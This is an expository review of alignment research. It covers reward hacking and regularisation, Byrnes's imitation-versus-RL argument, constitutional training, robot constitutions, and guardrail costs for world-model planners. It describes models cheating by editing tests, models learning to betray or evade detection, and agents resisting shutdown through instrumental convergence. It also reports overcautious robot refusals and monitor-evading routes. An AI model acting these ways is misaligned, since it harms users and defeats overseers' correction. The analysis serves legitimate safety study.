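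This may also explain why the penalty didn't help Liu and colleagues. If their judge overrated texts that Llama already wrote fairly often, no reasonable weight would have ruled those texts out. They didn't test this explanation. The size of the reward and the way it enters the update also differ between studies, so a weight of 0.1 in one isn't equivalent to 0.1 in another.

### Avoiding steep peaks in the reward

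The last row of the table comes from a method that doesn't compare the model with a base policy at all. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the output loses most of the score. Gradient regularisation therefore subtracts a cost for steepness:

maximise J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

Here φ stands for the network's weights, J is the average reward, and γ sets the strength. The gradient ∇J measures how quickly the reward changes with the weights. To estimate how this steepness changes, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes it again. An update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, a small increase compared with the more than seven seconds it takes to generate the answers.

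On a test of following general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat reference answers 59% of the time, compared with 53% under a KL penalty and 44% with neither. One small language model both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so exploiting its errors in training could also have raised the final score.

The formula contains no pretrained policy, so in principle it could apply to an agent that starts from random weights. But all these experiments started from pretrained language models. A preference for flat peaks also carries no information about what people do. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the reward could be wrong across a broad, flat region, in which case the method might encourage reward hacking. Llama's invented usage policies may be an example, since the same trick worked on many different requests.

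### Byrnes on imitation and observation

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining turns observed human behaviour directly into the model's own behaviour, with no reward and no wish to imitate, and that this has no close parallel in people. For example, when a writer's next word in the training text is "sorry", the update makes the model more likely to write "sorry" in that context. The model therefore picks up human-like habits along with human-like abilities.

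Byrnes gives the contrasting example of a reinforcement learner that sees a man, Ahmed, standing in a queue. The agent learns that standing there is possible, that Ahmed gets ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody objects. These facts give the agent a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to do what others do. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which an AI would have only if its designers found a way to build them into its reward. The robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC already uses recordings of people only to learn the results of movements.

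Byrnes divides language models' behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that turns into betrayal when the opportunity comes, and everything else, which is rude or incoherent. Human text contains far more of the first kind than the second. Preference fine-tuning removes most of the third, but raters can't tell the first two apart, so their ratio stays the same. This matches the formula for the best policy, in which two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. Training on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects this to increase the share of behaviour that ends in betrayal. An agent that never learned from human text would start with none of the nice behaviour that lasts.

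Byrnes calls this picture oversimplified and offers no measurements of the three shares. He relies on the general argument and on users' reports that models trained to reason lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He doesn't know whether better training environments could raise competence without reducing honesty.

On his account, the KL penalty protects a language model's abilities, because strong optimisation of a preference reward tends to make the model less capable. But a powerful reinforcement learner gets its abilities from strong optimisation, so holding it near its starting point would keep it from becoming useful. Its developers would therefore have a reason to leave the penalty out.

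### Counting the selection in bits

Byrnes says that the answer to why a language model does something competent is 99% that a person would have done it. To support this, he makes up plausible figures for a model asked for a difficult proof. The chance of a correct proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after preference fine-tuning and 30% after training on checkable tasks. Each doubling of the probability counts as one bit of selection:

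- pretraining: log₂(0.001 / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits
- all reinforcement learning: log₂(0.3 / 0.001) ≈ 8 bits
- total: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 164 bits

Pretraining therefore does about 95% of the selection, less than the 99% he claims. The exact share means little, because it depends mostly on the length of the answer. For a 100-token answer, which random weights would produce with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, pretraining's share rises to 99.5%.

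The count also weights all bits equally, even though most of pretraining's bits separate readable text from gibberish, which has little to do with whether the text is honest. The 8 bits from reinforcement learning are enough to raise the probability of an exploit from 0.1% to 30%, just as they did for the proof. So a model can get nearly all its selection from imitation and still behave badly because of the small amount from reinforcement learning.

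Byrnes adds that models don't always generalise as people would, and that the training text includes fiction as well as real conduct. He also expects his rule of thumb to fail if training on checkable tasks grows enough, and thinks people should then worry more about scheming.

### New abilities or more frequent old ones

Whether reinforcement learning is outweighing imitation depends partly on whether it adds new abilities. If the pretrained model can already solve a problem once in a few hundred attempts, reinforcement learning may only make it succeed more often. Li and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025) and several later papers for the view that training on checkable tasks sharpens a base model's abilities without expanding them. Byrnes also cites Yue and colleagues, but isn't sure how far to trust their numbers. A commenter on his post points to a May 2025 interview in which the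 AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken rejected this view. The commenter thinks the view may have held for the amount of training behind OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, but probably not for its successors.

Both sides could be right at different scales. Reinforcement learning can make a rare step common, then repeat the process from that new starting point. Five successive 300-fold gains, each the size of the one in Byrnes's example, would multiply a behaviour's probability by 2.4 trillion. Nobody could then find the behaviour by sampling from the pretrained model, even though each round only amplified something that already occurred. AlphaProof, which started from human proofs and then generated far more of its own, is a partial example.

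### When cheating spreads

Studies also disagree on whether reinforcement learning amplifies cheating. Li and colleagues' preregistered comparison of weak and strong test suites suggests that the wrong programs a trained model wrote were ones the base model had already written. But Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that a trace of cheating in earlier training data was enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it.

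The multiplication model offers a possible explanation. All problems share the same weights, so when the checker rejects a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes less likely on the others, and when the checker accepts it, it becomes more likely. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of those the checker accepted. With GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems on which a wrong answer was accepted no longer mattered. In Khalifa's experiment, the cheat was to edit the file containing the tests, which works on every task, while the flaws in the preregistered comparison were specific to each task. Li and colleagues haven't tested their explanation on full-sized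 models, and in their own model the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the learning rate.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as Li and colleagues summarise their work, found that reward hacking in production training generalised into broader misalignment. This would be hard to explain if training had only taught the model a trick such as editing test files, because a model that used that trick everywhere would still only be cheating at programming.

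One theory is that post-training selects among the human-like characters a model can play. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes this theory, in which "helpful" and "harmless" are real features that training can select for, but expresses doubt that it will fit future AI. In human writing, people who cheat also tend to do other dishonest things, so rewarding a model for cheating could select a character that is dishonest in other ways too. If so, the prior learned from imitating human text helps both good and bad behaviour spread. An agent trained without human text might exploit its reward without becoming generally hostile, but teaching it honesty on one task might not make it honest on others.

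### Replies to Byrnes

Some critics think developers can keep reward hacking under control. A commenter notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 visibly hacked its rewards and that Claude 4 did so much less after the company worked on the problem. A model that remained dangerous despite such work would have to cheat only when it expected to get away with it, which is more sophisticated than the hacks seen so far. Byrnes agrees that developers can reduce cheating, but answers that penalizing cheating also penalizes getting caught, so a model could learn to avoid either one. Correcting it after a serious betrayal would be too late. He thinks models already understand their situation well enough for this to be possible.

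Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that aligning language models can be very different from aligning agents such as MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned games through reinforcement learning and planning. But he expects preference training, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI to transfer to such agents. He also thinks a future system like MuZero would probably contain a language model, which would make the change more gradual than Byrnes expects.

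Friendly behaviour in current products doesn't settle the dispute. The host of *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was surprised that Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly, but Byrnes's account also predicts that a model which gets most of its abilities from imitation will be mostly benign. Better evidence would come from a system that gets much more of its ability from reinforcement learning, in situations where it would benefit from betrayal.

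Another commenter on Byrnes's post proposes building such systems in stages, starting from a language model and gradually adding more reinforcement learning and continual learning. Researchers could then develop safety methods on systems that have most of the dangerous properties but not all. The commenter still finds the last stage frightening, because researchers would first test the methods against all of these properties together in a system that might be too capable to correct.

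## Can written principles train an AI that does not understand language?

Written principles can train an AI that does not understand language only if another system reads them and scores the AI's behaviour against them. The second stage of constitutional training works this way, with one language model judging the answers of another. Researchers have used similar judges to reward game-playing agents, and Google DeepMind has tested written rules for robots. For a planner, someone must first describe its behaviour to the judge, and dangerous behaviour can look safe in a description.

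### Drafts, critiques and comparisons

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to be harmless without asking people which answers were harmful. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

1. The helpful model drafts an answer, which recommends an app for breaking into the network.
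2. The model criticises its draft by a written principle. Here the principle asks for anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and the critique objects that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy.
3. The model rewrites the answer, which now advises against hacking. The researchers ran the critique and revision four times per request, each time with one of 16 principles drawn at random.
4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests paired with the revised answers, adding ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
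5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a request. A separate language model, the judge, picks the less harmful one by a principle.
6. A preference model learns to predict the judge's choices, and reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model on its scores.

The judge's choice in step 5 is a probability. If the judge gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, the label is

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

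Training the preference model on such probabilities worked much better than training it on plain zeros and ones.

Few of the steps require a model to understand a principle:

| Step | Reads a principle | Applies it to a case | Writes an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | no | no | no |
| Critique | yes | yes | no |
| Revision | yes | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | no |
| Comparison by the judge | yes | yes | no |
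| Reinforcement learning | no | no | no |

The model being trained imitates revised answers during fine-tuning and receives scores during reinforcement learning, but it is never given the principles. It still needs language because its answers are text.

The judge made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and people made 135,296 for helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human judgments of harm. With too much training, though, the models became overly harsh or added stock phrases that the preference model evidently scored highly, such as telling users that they were "valued, and cared for".

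### Models that learn the document itself

Anthropic now also trains Claude on its constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data, including data that helps it learn and understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers.

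The document published in January 2026 is over 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*, much longer than the 16 principles of 2022. Willison describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used that document in Claude's training. A model without language can't learn from a text in this way, although it could still be trained on rankings made by Claude.

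OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written specification before it answers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Guan and colleagues (2024) in which this made models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Because the model being trained must itself read and reason about the specification, deliberative alignment depends even more than the original constitutional method on that model understanding language.

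### How well a model must read and write

Bai and colleagues tested language models of different sizes as judges of 438 pairs of answers. Larger models picked the better answer more often, and they improved further when they reasoned before choosing. Small models revised their answers better when they wrote a critique first, but this made little difference for large models. Even the 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts.

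A smaller model's poor writing can damage its training. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the method on Llama 3-8B. The model wrote its own critiques and revisions, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, made the comparisons for the second stage. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, but the average helpfulness score also fell, by 9.8%. Even after training on GPT-4o's comparisons, the final model sometimes ended its answers by thanking the user and wishing them a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to revisions full of repeated emojis, which the model had imitated in fine-tuning.

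Other small models failed at the critique. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful requests. The study first removed each model's refusal direction so that it would answer, then prompted it for a draft, a critique and a revision, without any training. The two models based on Llama improved most. Critiques from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often missed the harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1's critiques tended to identify the problem, but its revisions then added a warning and kept the dangerous content.

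The models were about equally large, so size can't explain these differences. Removing refusals also did more damage to Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. On a test of everyday morality, Qwen2.5's score fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, because the model answered "no" almost every time it was asked whether something was wrong. It could still recognise harm in multiple-choice questions. This matters when choosing a judge, because the comparison in step 5 is a multiple-choice question and requires no rewriting.

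### A judge for an agent that cannot read

If the judge reads the principles and the learner receives only scores, the learner's outputs don't have to be text. They could be moves in a game, as long as something describes the moves to the judge.

*Motif* (2023) does this for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game prints short messages about what happens, which serve as captions. A language model compares pairs of captions, and a reward model learns to predict the language model's preferences. The agent then trains on this learned reward plus the game's own. *Motif* ignores small values of the learned reward because the language model's judgments are imperfect and those values contain much of the noise.

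The judge's instructions resemble a very short constitution. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, a 2024 paper that uses the same game, uses a prompt with instructions to recall what the model knows about NetHack and to prefer play that raises the score, for instance by killing monsters or going down the stairs. The model must then analyse both descriptions, using only what they contain and its knowledge of the game, and name the better one or neither. The prompt includes a warning that a description may be empty. The judge can't consider an event if the game prints no message about it, even when the event is visible on the screen.

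*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) collects the judgments while the agent is learning. The judge's reward has a weight β:

r = r_game + β r_judge

The researchers set β to 0.1 when the game's score gave frequent rewards and to 0.4 for tasks with rare ones. In one such task, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a character called the Oracle and no points for anything else. They also trained agents on the judge's reward alone to see more clearly what it encouraged.

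These designs show how a language model can reward an agent that doesn't produce text. They are weaker evidence about agents that use no language at all, because the agent in *Motif* also takes the game's messages as input. Progress in NetHack is also much easier to describe than harm to a person.

A language model can also write the reward as program code. The code can read positions and speeds directly, so nobody has to caption each attempt, but it can use only what the simulator or the robot's sensors measure. If no sensor detects people, the code can't penalise a movement for endangering them.

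### Constitutions for robots

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind put the rules into the prompt of a language model that controls or checks a robot, rather than training a robot on them. An earlier robot constitution was written by hand, which made it hard to cover rare dangers, so they generated rules from pictures of dangerous situations.

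The process started with ordinary images taken by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. A language model suggested a change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image model made the edit. The language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. To refine a rule, it generated a case in which the rule gave the wrong result and amended the rule to handle that case.

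The ASIMOV benchmark uses such scenes, together with situations based on hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The model must decide whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks the constitution, and an answer is correct if it matches the human label. In a second, adversarial condition, the model is instructed to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows the percentage agreement with people for a few of them.

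| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 |

The longest constitution had the best average, 84.3% compared with 58.6% for no constitution. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the adversarial condition. In the normal condition, it gained only 4 points, and a two-line constitution did slightly better. A short rule about being good relies on the model's own idea of goodness, but a model with reversed values can still apply a rule against leaving a fenced area.

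Sermanet and colleagues point out that the comparison with no constitution isn't quite fair. Without a constitution, the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, and the adversarial prompt directly reversed that judgment. Luck may also have contributed to the best scores, since there were hundreds of constitutions to choose from.

In live tests, the rules sometimes blocked harmless actions. A model refused to approve cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, and it objected to cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues suggest a separate "safety brain" that checks the main model's commands before the robot carries them out. They tested this check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already made the main model issue a dangerous command. The checking model caught all seven commands with some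 constitutions, but it also did so without a constitution when its prompt included an instruction to reason and a warning about manipulation.

The check works only if the judge has trustworthy information about the scene. Sermanet and colleagues left out attacks on robots whose controllers saw only text. If a message describes a bomb on the robot's back as a cake, a judge with no other information cannot detect the bomb, whatever constitution it uses.

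### From text to pictures and movement

Jindal and colleagues built a second version of the benchmark with video and physical limits. In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely injury from a written description in 92.3% of cases on average. On video, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even in text, the best models judged the effect of an action correctly only 74% of the time.

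In another test, the models had to point to objects in a picture that a robot could handle under a written rule, such as a limit on weight or grip. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a model for robot reasoning on 200 examples. It had to reason by listing the objects, checking each against the rule and pointing only to the permitted ones, and reinforcement learning penalised any forbidden choice. The trained model broke the rules less often than any of the others. This method is close to deliberative alignment, and it worked because the model could read the rule.

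Recognising danger also doesn't ensure a safe plan. The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes models that recognised household hazards well but rejected almost no dangerous instructions. Some newer models do better in at least one situation. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials.

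In Google's current robots, a language-based reasoning model plans the task and talks to people, while a vision-language-action model controls the body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for help when it is uncertain. The reasoning model can also stop the robot when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports better adherence to safety instructions but warns users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the previous generation, in which separate low-level systems handle collision avoidance. A written rule can govern the reasoning model in such a robot without changing what the vision-language-action model has learned.

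### "Do not endanger bystanders"

Consider a wheeled robot that carries a box through a warehouse, past a worker kneeling beside a shelf. It has a world-model planner like V-JEPA 2-AC, with predicted features ẑ and goal features g. Its developer wants it to follow the principle "do not endanger bystanders", so they add a penalty to the planner's score:

E = ‖ẑ − g‖₁ + λD

D is the judge's probability that the route breaks the principle, and λ sets how much weight D gets. The judge can't read ẑ, so a captioning model must first describe the predicted route in words, such as "The robot carries a box past a person and reaches the loading bay."

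That sentence fits both a route two metres from the worker and one that passes 30 centimetres away at 1.5 metres per second, which would leave the worker 0.2 seconds to react. To tell the routes apart, the judge needs the distance and the speed. It may also need the weight of the box, the direction the worker is facing, and whether the worker knows that the robot is coming.

Danger also depends on what could happen, but the planner predicts only one course of events for each route. If the worker stays still in that prediction, the caption describes an uneventful trip, even if there is a one-in-twenty chance that the worker will stand up.

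The developer could add measured distances and speeds to every caption, but someone would then have to decide in advance which measurements matter, making the principle more like a hand-written cost function. Showing the judge a video would keep more detail, but V-JEPA 2 doesn't produce pictures, and a captioner attached to its features might describe a clear corridor just because most corridors are clear. Judgments of timing are also unreliable on real video. In tests by Jindal and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment for preventing an injury within half a second of the human answer in only 56% of clips, and this robot travels 75 centimetres in half a second.

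The planner's search makes rare mistakes much more important. Suppose 400 of its candidate routes are dangerous shortcuts that reach the goal faster than any safe route. Suppose also that the captioner and judge together miss the danger in 1% of them, independently of one another. The chance that at least one shortcut gets through is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The planner then picks that shortcut, because it has a low penalty and the best score for reaching the goal. A judge that is right about 99% of randomly chosen routes therefore gives little protection against a planner that searches for the best-scoring one. The exact figure would differ in practice because real errors would not be independent, but a shared blind spot could let through a whole group of similar routes.

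The principle doesn't become part of the planner, even when the judge makes no mistakes. The planner's world model predicts what will happen on a route, but only the judge's penalty makes harm to the worker count against that route. The planner goes back to the shortcuts as soon as the judge is removed.

The developer could instead train a policy on the judge's scores, so that the judge isn't needed after training. The policy could score well by keeping away from people, or by turning so that the box hides the worker from the camera and the caption no longer mentions a person. A language model in constitutional training can at least draw on what it learned about danger from human writing, though it may also learn only to get high scores from the judge. A policy without language gets a number for each route, and the number doesn't show whether it came from keeping a distance or from the camera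 angle.

The developer could find out which one the policy learned by measuring the robot's distance from people with a second camera that the captioner never uses. The test should include routes on which the box blocks the robot's own view. If the robot keeps its distance only when the worker is visible to the captioner, the policy has learned to avoid bad captions and still endangers the worker.

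## How is an agent given goals when its goals and actions are not words?

People give a chat model its goals in sentences, and the model fills in much of what they leave unsaid. Developers can give goals to an agent that doesn't use language through a formula, a picture or recordings of good behaviour, but they then have to supply the common sense themselves. Written reasoning is harder to replace than written goals. Many models now reason in writing before they act, so people can check their reasons as well as their actions.

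### What a prompt leaves unsaid

Developers usually put a system prompt, a text describing the model's job and its limits, before every conversation. Suppose it tells the model to book hotel rooms for users. The developers don't have to add that the model shouldn't book 200 rooms to be sure of getting one. The model learned from text in which people handle such requests sensibly, so it is likely to respond sensibly too. Prompting therefore depends on the imitation prior, the model's tendency to act as people do, as well as on the text interface. An agent that understood English but lacked this tendency could know exactly what the user meant and still book 200 rooms if its reward favoured that.

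Byrnes expects future agents to get their goals from a reward function rather than a system prompt. A reward function is program code, and training follows what the code computes, even if the programmer meant something else. He writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that he can understand other researchers' optimism if he imagines a far more capable Claude that puts someone's long-term interests first because its system prompt tells it to.

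### Formulas, pictures, recordings and attached language

A reward or cost function assigns a number to a situation. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may never use the function after training. A planner uses its cost function for every decision, so its developer can change the goal without retraining anything. Either kind of agent goes wrong where the number doesn't match what the developer wants. Byrnes describes PlayFun, a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

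A second mismatch can arise inside the agent, between the reward function and the critic, a network many agents use to evaluate plans by predicting future reward. The critic's predictions may be accurate in familiar situations but wrong for a new kind of plan. Byrnes thinks this matters less for an agent that keeps learning, because the real reward corrects the critic as soon as the agent tries the plan. The correction comes too late if the plan can't be undone, for example if the agent edits its own reward function. An agent with frozen weights doesn't get the correction at all.

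A developer who gives the agent a picture of the goal doesn't have to write a formula for each task. In tests by Assran and colleagues, V-JEPA 2-AC moved a cup to the right place in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 15% for the vision-language-action model Octo. But people had already divided the task into stages, with one picture each of the cup in the gripper, near its destination and in place.

The planner also measures closeness in features, which is only a rough guide to physical closeness. In one reaching test, it gave its best score to a sideways step about half as long as the correct one. Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They leave goals in language to future work, which would have to connect the world model to a language model. A picture can show a result, but it can't express a ban or a condition such as "only if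 nobody is using it".

Demonstrations put the goal into the training data. Behaviour cloning trains the network to lower the loss −log π(a | s), where a is the movement the operator made in situation s. This loss does not distinguish what the operator wanted from what the operator happened to do. For example, when Assran and colleagues trained Octo for the comparison, they took random stretches of recordings and used a frame up to 20 steps ahead as the goal, whether or not the operator had been trying to reach it.

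Developers could instead try to infer a cost function that assigns low cost to what people did in the recordings. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Too many cost functions fit the same recordings. A function that assigns zero cost to everything fits any recording, and so does one that rewards the operator's habits along with the purpose. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) lists learning costs from observed behaviour among the problems still to solve.

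The remaining option is to give language as an input to a policy that outputs only actions. A language encoder turns the instruction into a vector e, and the policy π(a | s, e) chooses movements from the camera image and the vector together. Google DeepMind's SIMA agents, which play video games by keyboard and mouse, first learned to follow instructions from recordings of human players. This kind of training teaches a policy what instructions mean only to the extent that different instructions are paired with different movements. If every recording that shows a certain drawer also shows someone opening it, the policy can predict the movements perfectly without using the instruction. This may be why the robot model π0.5 carried out tasks that Grant and colleagues had told it not to do. In Gemini Robotics, a separate reasoning model can interpret a vague request sensibly and give the controller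 shorter instructions, but the controller still has to turn those into movement.

### Tidying a room in three ways

Suppose a household robot has to tidy a living room. Twelve things are on the floor, including books, a mug, a half-finished jigsaw puzzle and a visitor's handbag.

If the owner writes "tidy the room", a language model can break the task into steps, which will probably include shelving the books and taking the mug to the kitchen. It may leave the puzzle alone or ask about it, since people who write about tidying know that someone may want to finish it. The owner can read the steps before the robot moves and add that the handbag should stay where it is, but even a correct plan doesn't ensure that the arm will hold the mug upright.

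If the owner supplies a photograph of the tidy room, a planner will favour any movements whose predicted result looks like the photograph. Shelving the books scores well because the photograph shows them on the shelf. The mug belongs in a cupboard, but the photograph shows only the closed door, so pushing the mug behind the sofa scores as well as putting it away. The puzzle and the handbag aren't in the photograph, so moving them out of sight raises the score. If the owner took the photograph at noon, turning on the lights in the evening might raise it too. A planner like V-JEPA 2-AC couldn't work from one photograph. It would need three pictures for each object, or 36 in total, and the person who made them would have decided where everything goes.

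The third way is a cost on misplaced objects, with a small charge for time so that the robot doesn't dawdle:

E = (objects on the floor) + 0.1 × (minutes taken)

| Plan | Objects on the floor | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Put everything where it belongs | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Shut everything in the wardrobe | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Throw everything out of the window | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |

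The planner chooses the window. If the developer adds a penalty point for each object outside the room, the window's total penalty is 12.3 and the planner chooses the wardrobe. The developer can then list where objects belong and add a point for each one that is elsewhere. This raises the wardrobe's penalty to 12.5, and putting things where they belong has the lowest penalty. But on the list, the puzzle belongs in its box, so the robot breaks up the puzzle, and the list has no entry for the handbag.

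One advantage of a cost function over a prompt is that the developer can compute any plan's score in advance and get the same answer every time, whereas a language model may respond differently to the same prompt. But the developer has to think of a bad plan before they can check its score.

### LeCun's guardrail costs

Yann LeCun wants to put safety into the planner's search itself. His agent would choose the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

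C(s_T) + ∑ₜ ∑ᵢ λᵢ Gᵢ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the world that the agent predicts for step t. The task cost C measures how far the final state is from the goal. Each guardrail Gᵢ measures one kind of danger, and λᵢ sets its weight. The designers fix the guardrails in advance, and no later training changes them. Guardrails apply to every step of a plan, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC scores only the end.

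LeCun argues that such an agent could be safe by construction, while fine-tuning can't make a language model safe. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the acceptable range, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 500, that is 0.7%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but models that reason at length often correct their own mistakes. LeCun's planner also uses its own predictions as input, and Assran and colleagues report that these become less accurate with each step. The planner can correct itself by observing its surroundings again after every movement, but a guardrail can penalise only the dangers that the world model predicts.

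Real outcomes are uncertain, so the designers also have to decide how to count a small risk. LeCun suggests planning for either the average case or the worst case. Suppose that hitting a child carries a penalty of 100 points and that a shortcut through the living room has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The average penalty is 0.1 points, the same as for one minute in the tidying example. Worst-case planning counts the full 100 points and rules out the shortcut, but it would also rule out most other movements near people. Designers could raise the penalty or set a limit on acceptable risk, but someone would have to choose the number.

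### Byrnes's objection

LeCun described an earlier version in his 2022 paper on the architecture, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In that version, the fixed part is an "intrinsic cost", which computes the agent's discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded rules as examples of what it would register. A trainable critic predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

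Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts the general design but objects that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper mentions hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives. A robot whose intrinsic cost rises when its battery is low has a reason to stop people from withholding electricity. It might persuade them not to, or arrange to recharge without anyone's permission. Almost any goal gives a capable agent similar reasons to gain power and stay in operation, a pattern that researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes argues that removing the three drives wouldn't be enough, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and a goal such as designing a better solar cell leads to the same problem.

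The paper also suggests drives for kindness, such as finding human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. It doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes guesses at a method:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy, is praising the robot or is in pain.
2. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the robot.
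3. The developers freeze this network and build it into the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes then imagines people strapped to beds on a constant supply of heroin, thanking the AI for it. The network might score this scene very highly, because the people would be happy, in company, full of praise and free of pain. The agent might also discover that certain textures in a video produce absurdly high scores, and start making such videos for itself. LeCun wants the cost to stay unchanged so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour, but keeping the network unchanged also preserves its errors. The critic makes further errors when it judges plans unlike anything the agent has tried. As with the judge of warehouse routes, a search for the best score tends to find plans that the scorer misjudges.

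Byrnes admits that LeCun may have had a different method in mind. He also thinks a solution exists in principle, because something in the human brain makes most people care about others. In *Foom & Doom 2* he guesses that the human genome does this with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. Both men want designers to write an agent's basic drives by hand, but they disagree about how much of that work remains.

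In his Harvard lecture, given the year after Byrnes's post, LeCun briefly proposes solving alignment by trial and error in isolated test systems, and he compares writing objectives for AI to making laws. The comparison supports Byrnes as much as LeCun. Laws are in words, and courts can ask what the lawmakers meant when someone finds a loophole. Most people also have their own reasons not to hurt others, and Byrnes says nobody can write those reasons for an AI. Trial and error would catch the robot that throws books out of the window, but it would be less useful against a plan that the agent can carry out only after it leaves the test system.

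Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, accepts that LeCun's original architecture needs changes and proposes some that might deal with the problems Byrnes raised. LeCun was still proposing guardrails in April 2026, in his Brown University lecture *World Models*. His example of a task cost is the distance to Paris when planning a trip from New York, but he gives no comparable formula for a guardrail.

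Engineers can already write useful guardrails for a robot with a narrow job, such as a speed limit near people or a cap on grip force, because sensors can measure speed and force. A general-purpose agent would need a guardrail against plans that a person would object to if they understood them, but no sensor measures whether a person would object.

### Reasoning that people can read

A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. A monitor, usually another language model, reads this text and flags signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by some 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. When models cheat in training or follow instructions an attacker has planted on a website, they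 often say so in their chain of thought, sometimes in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

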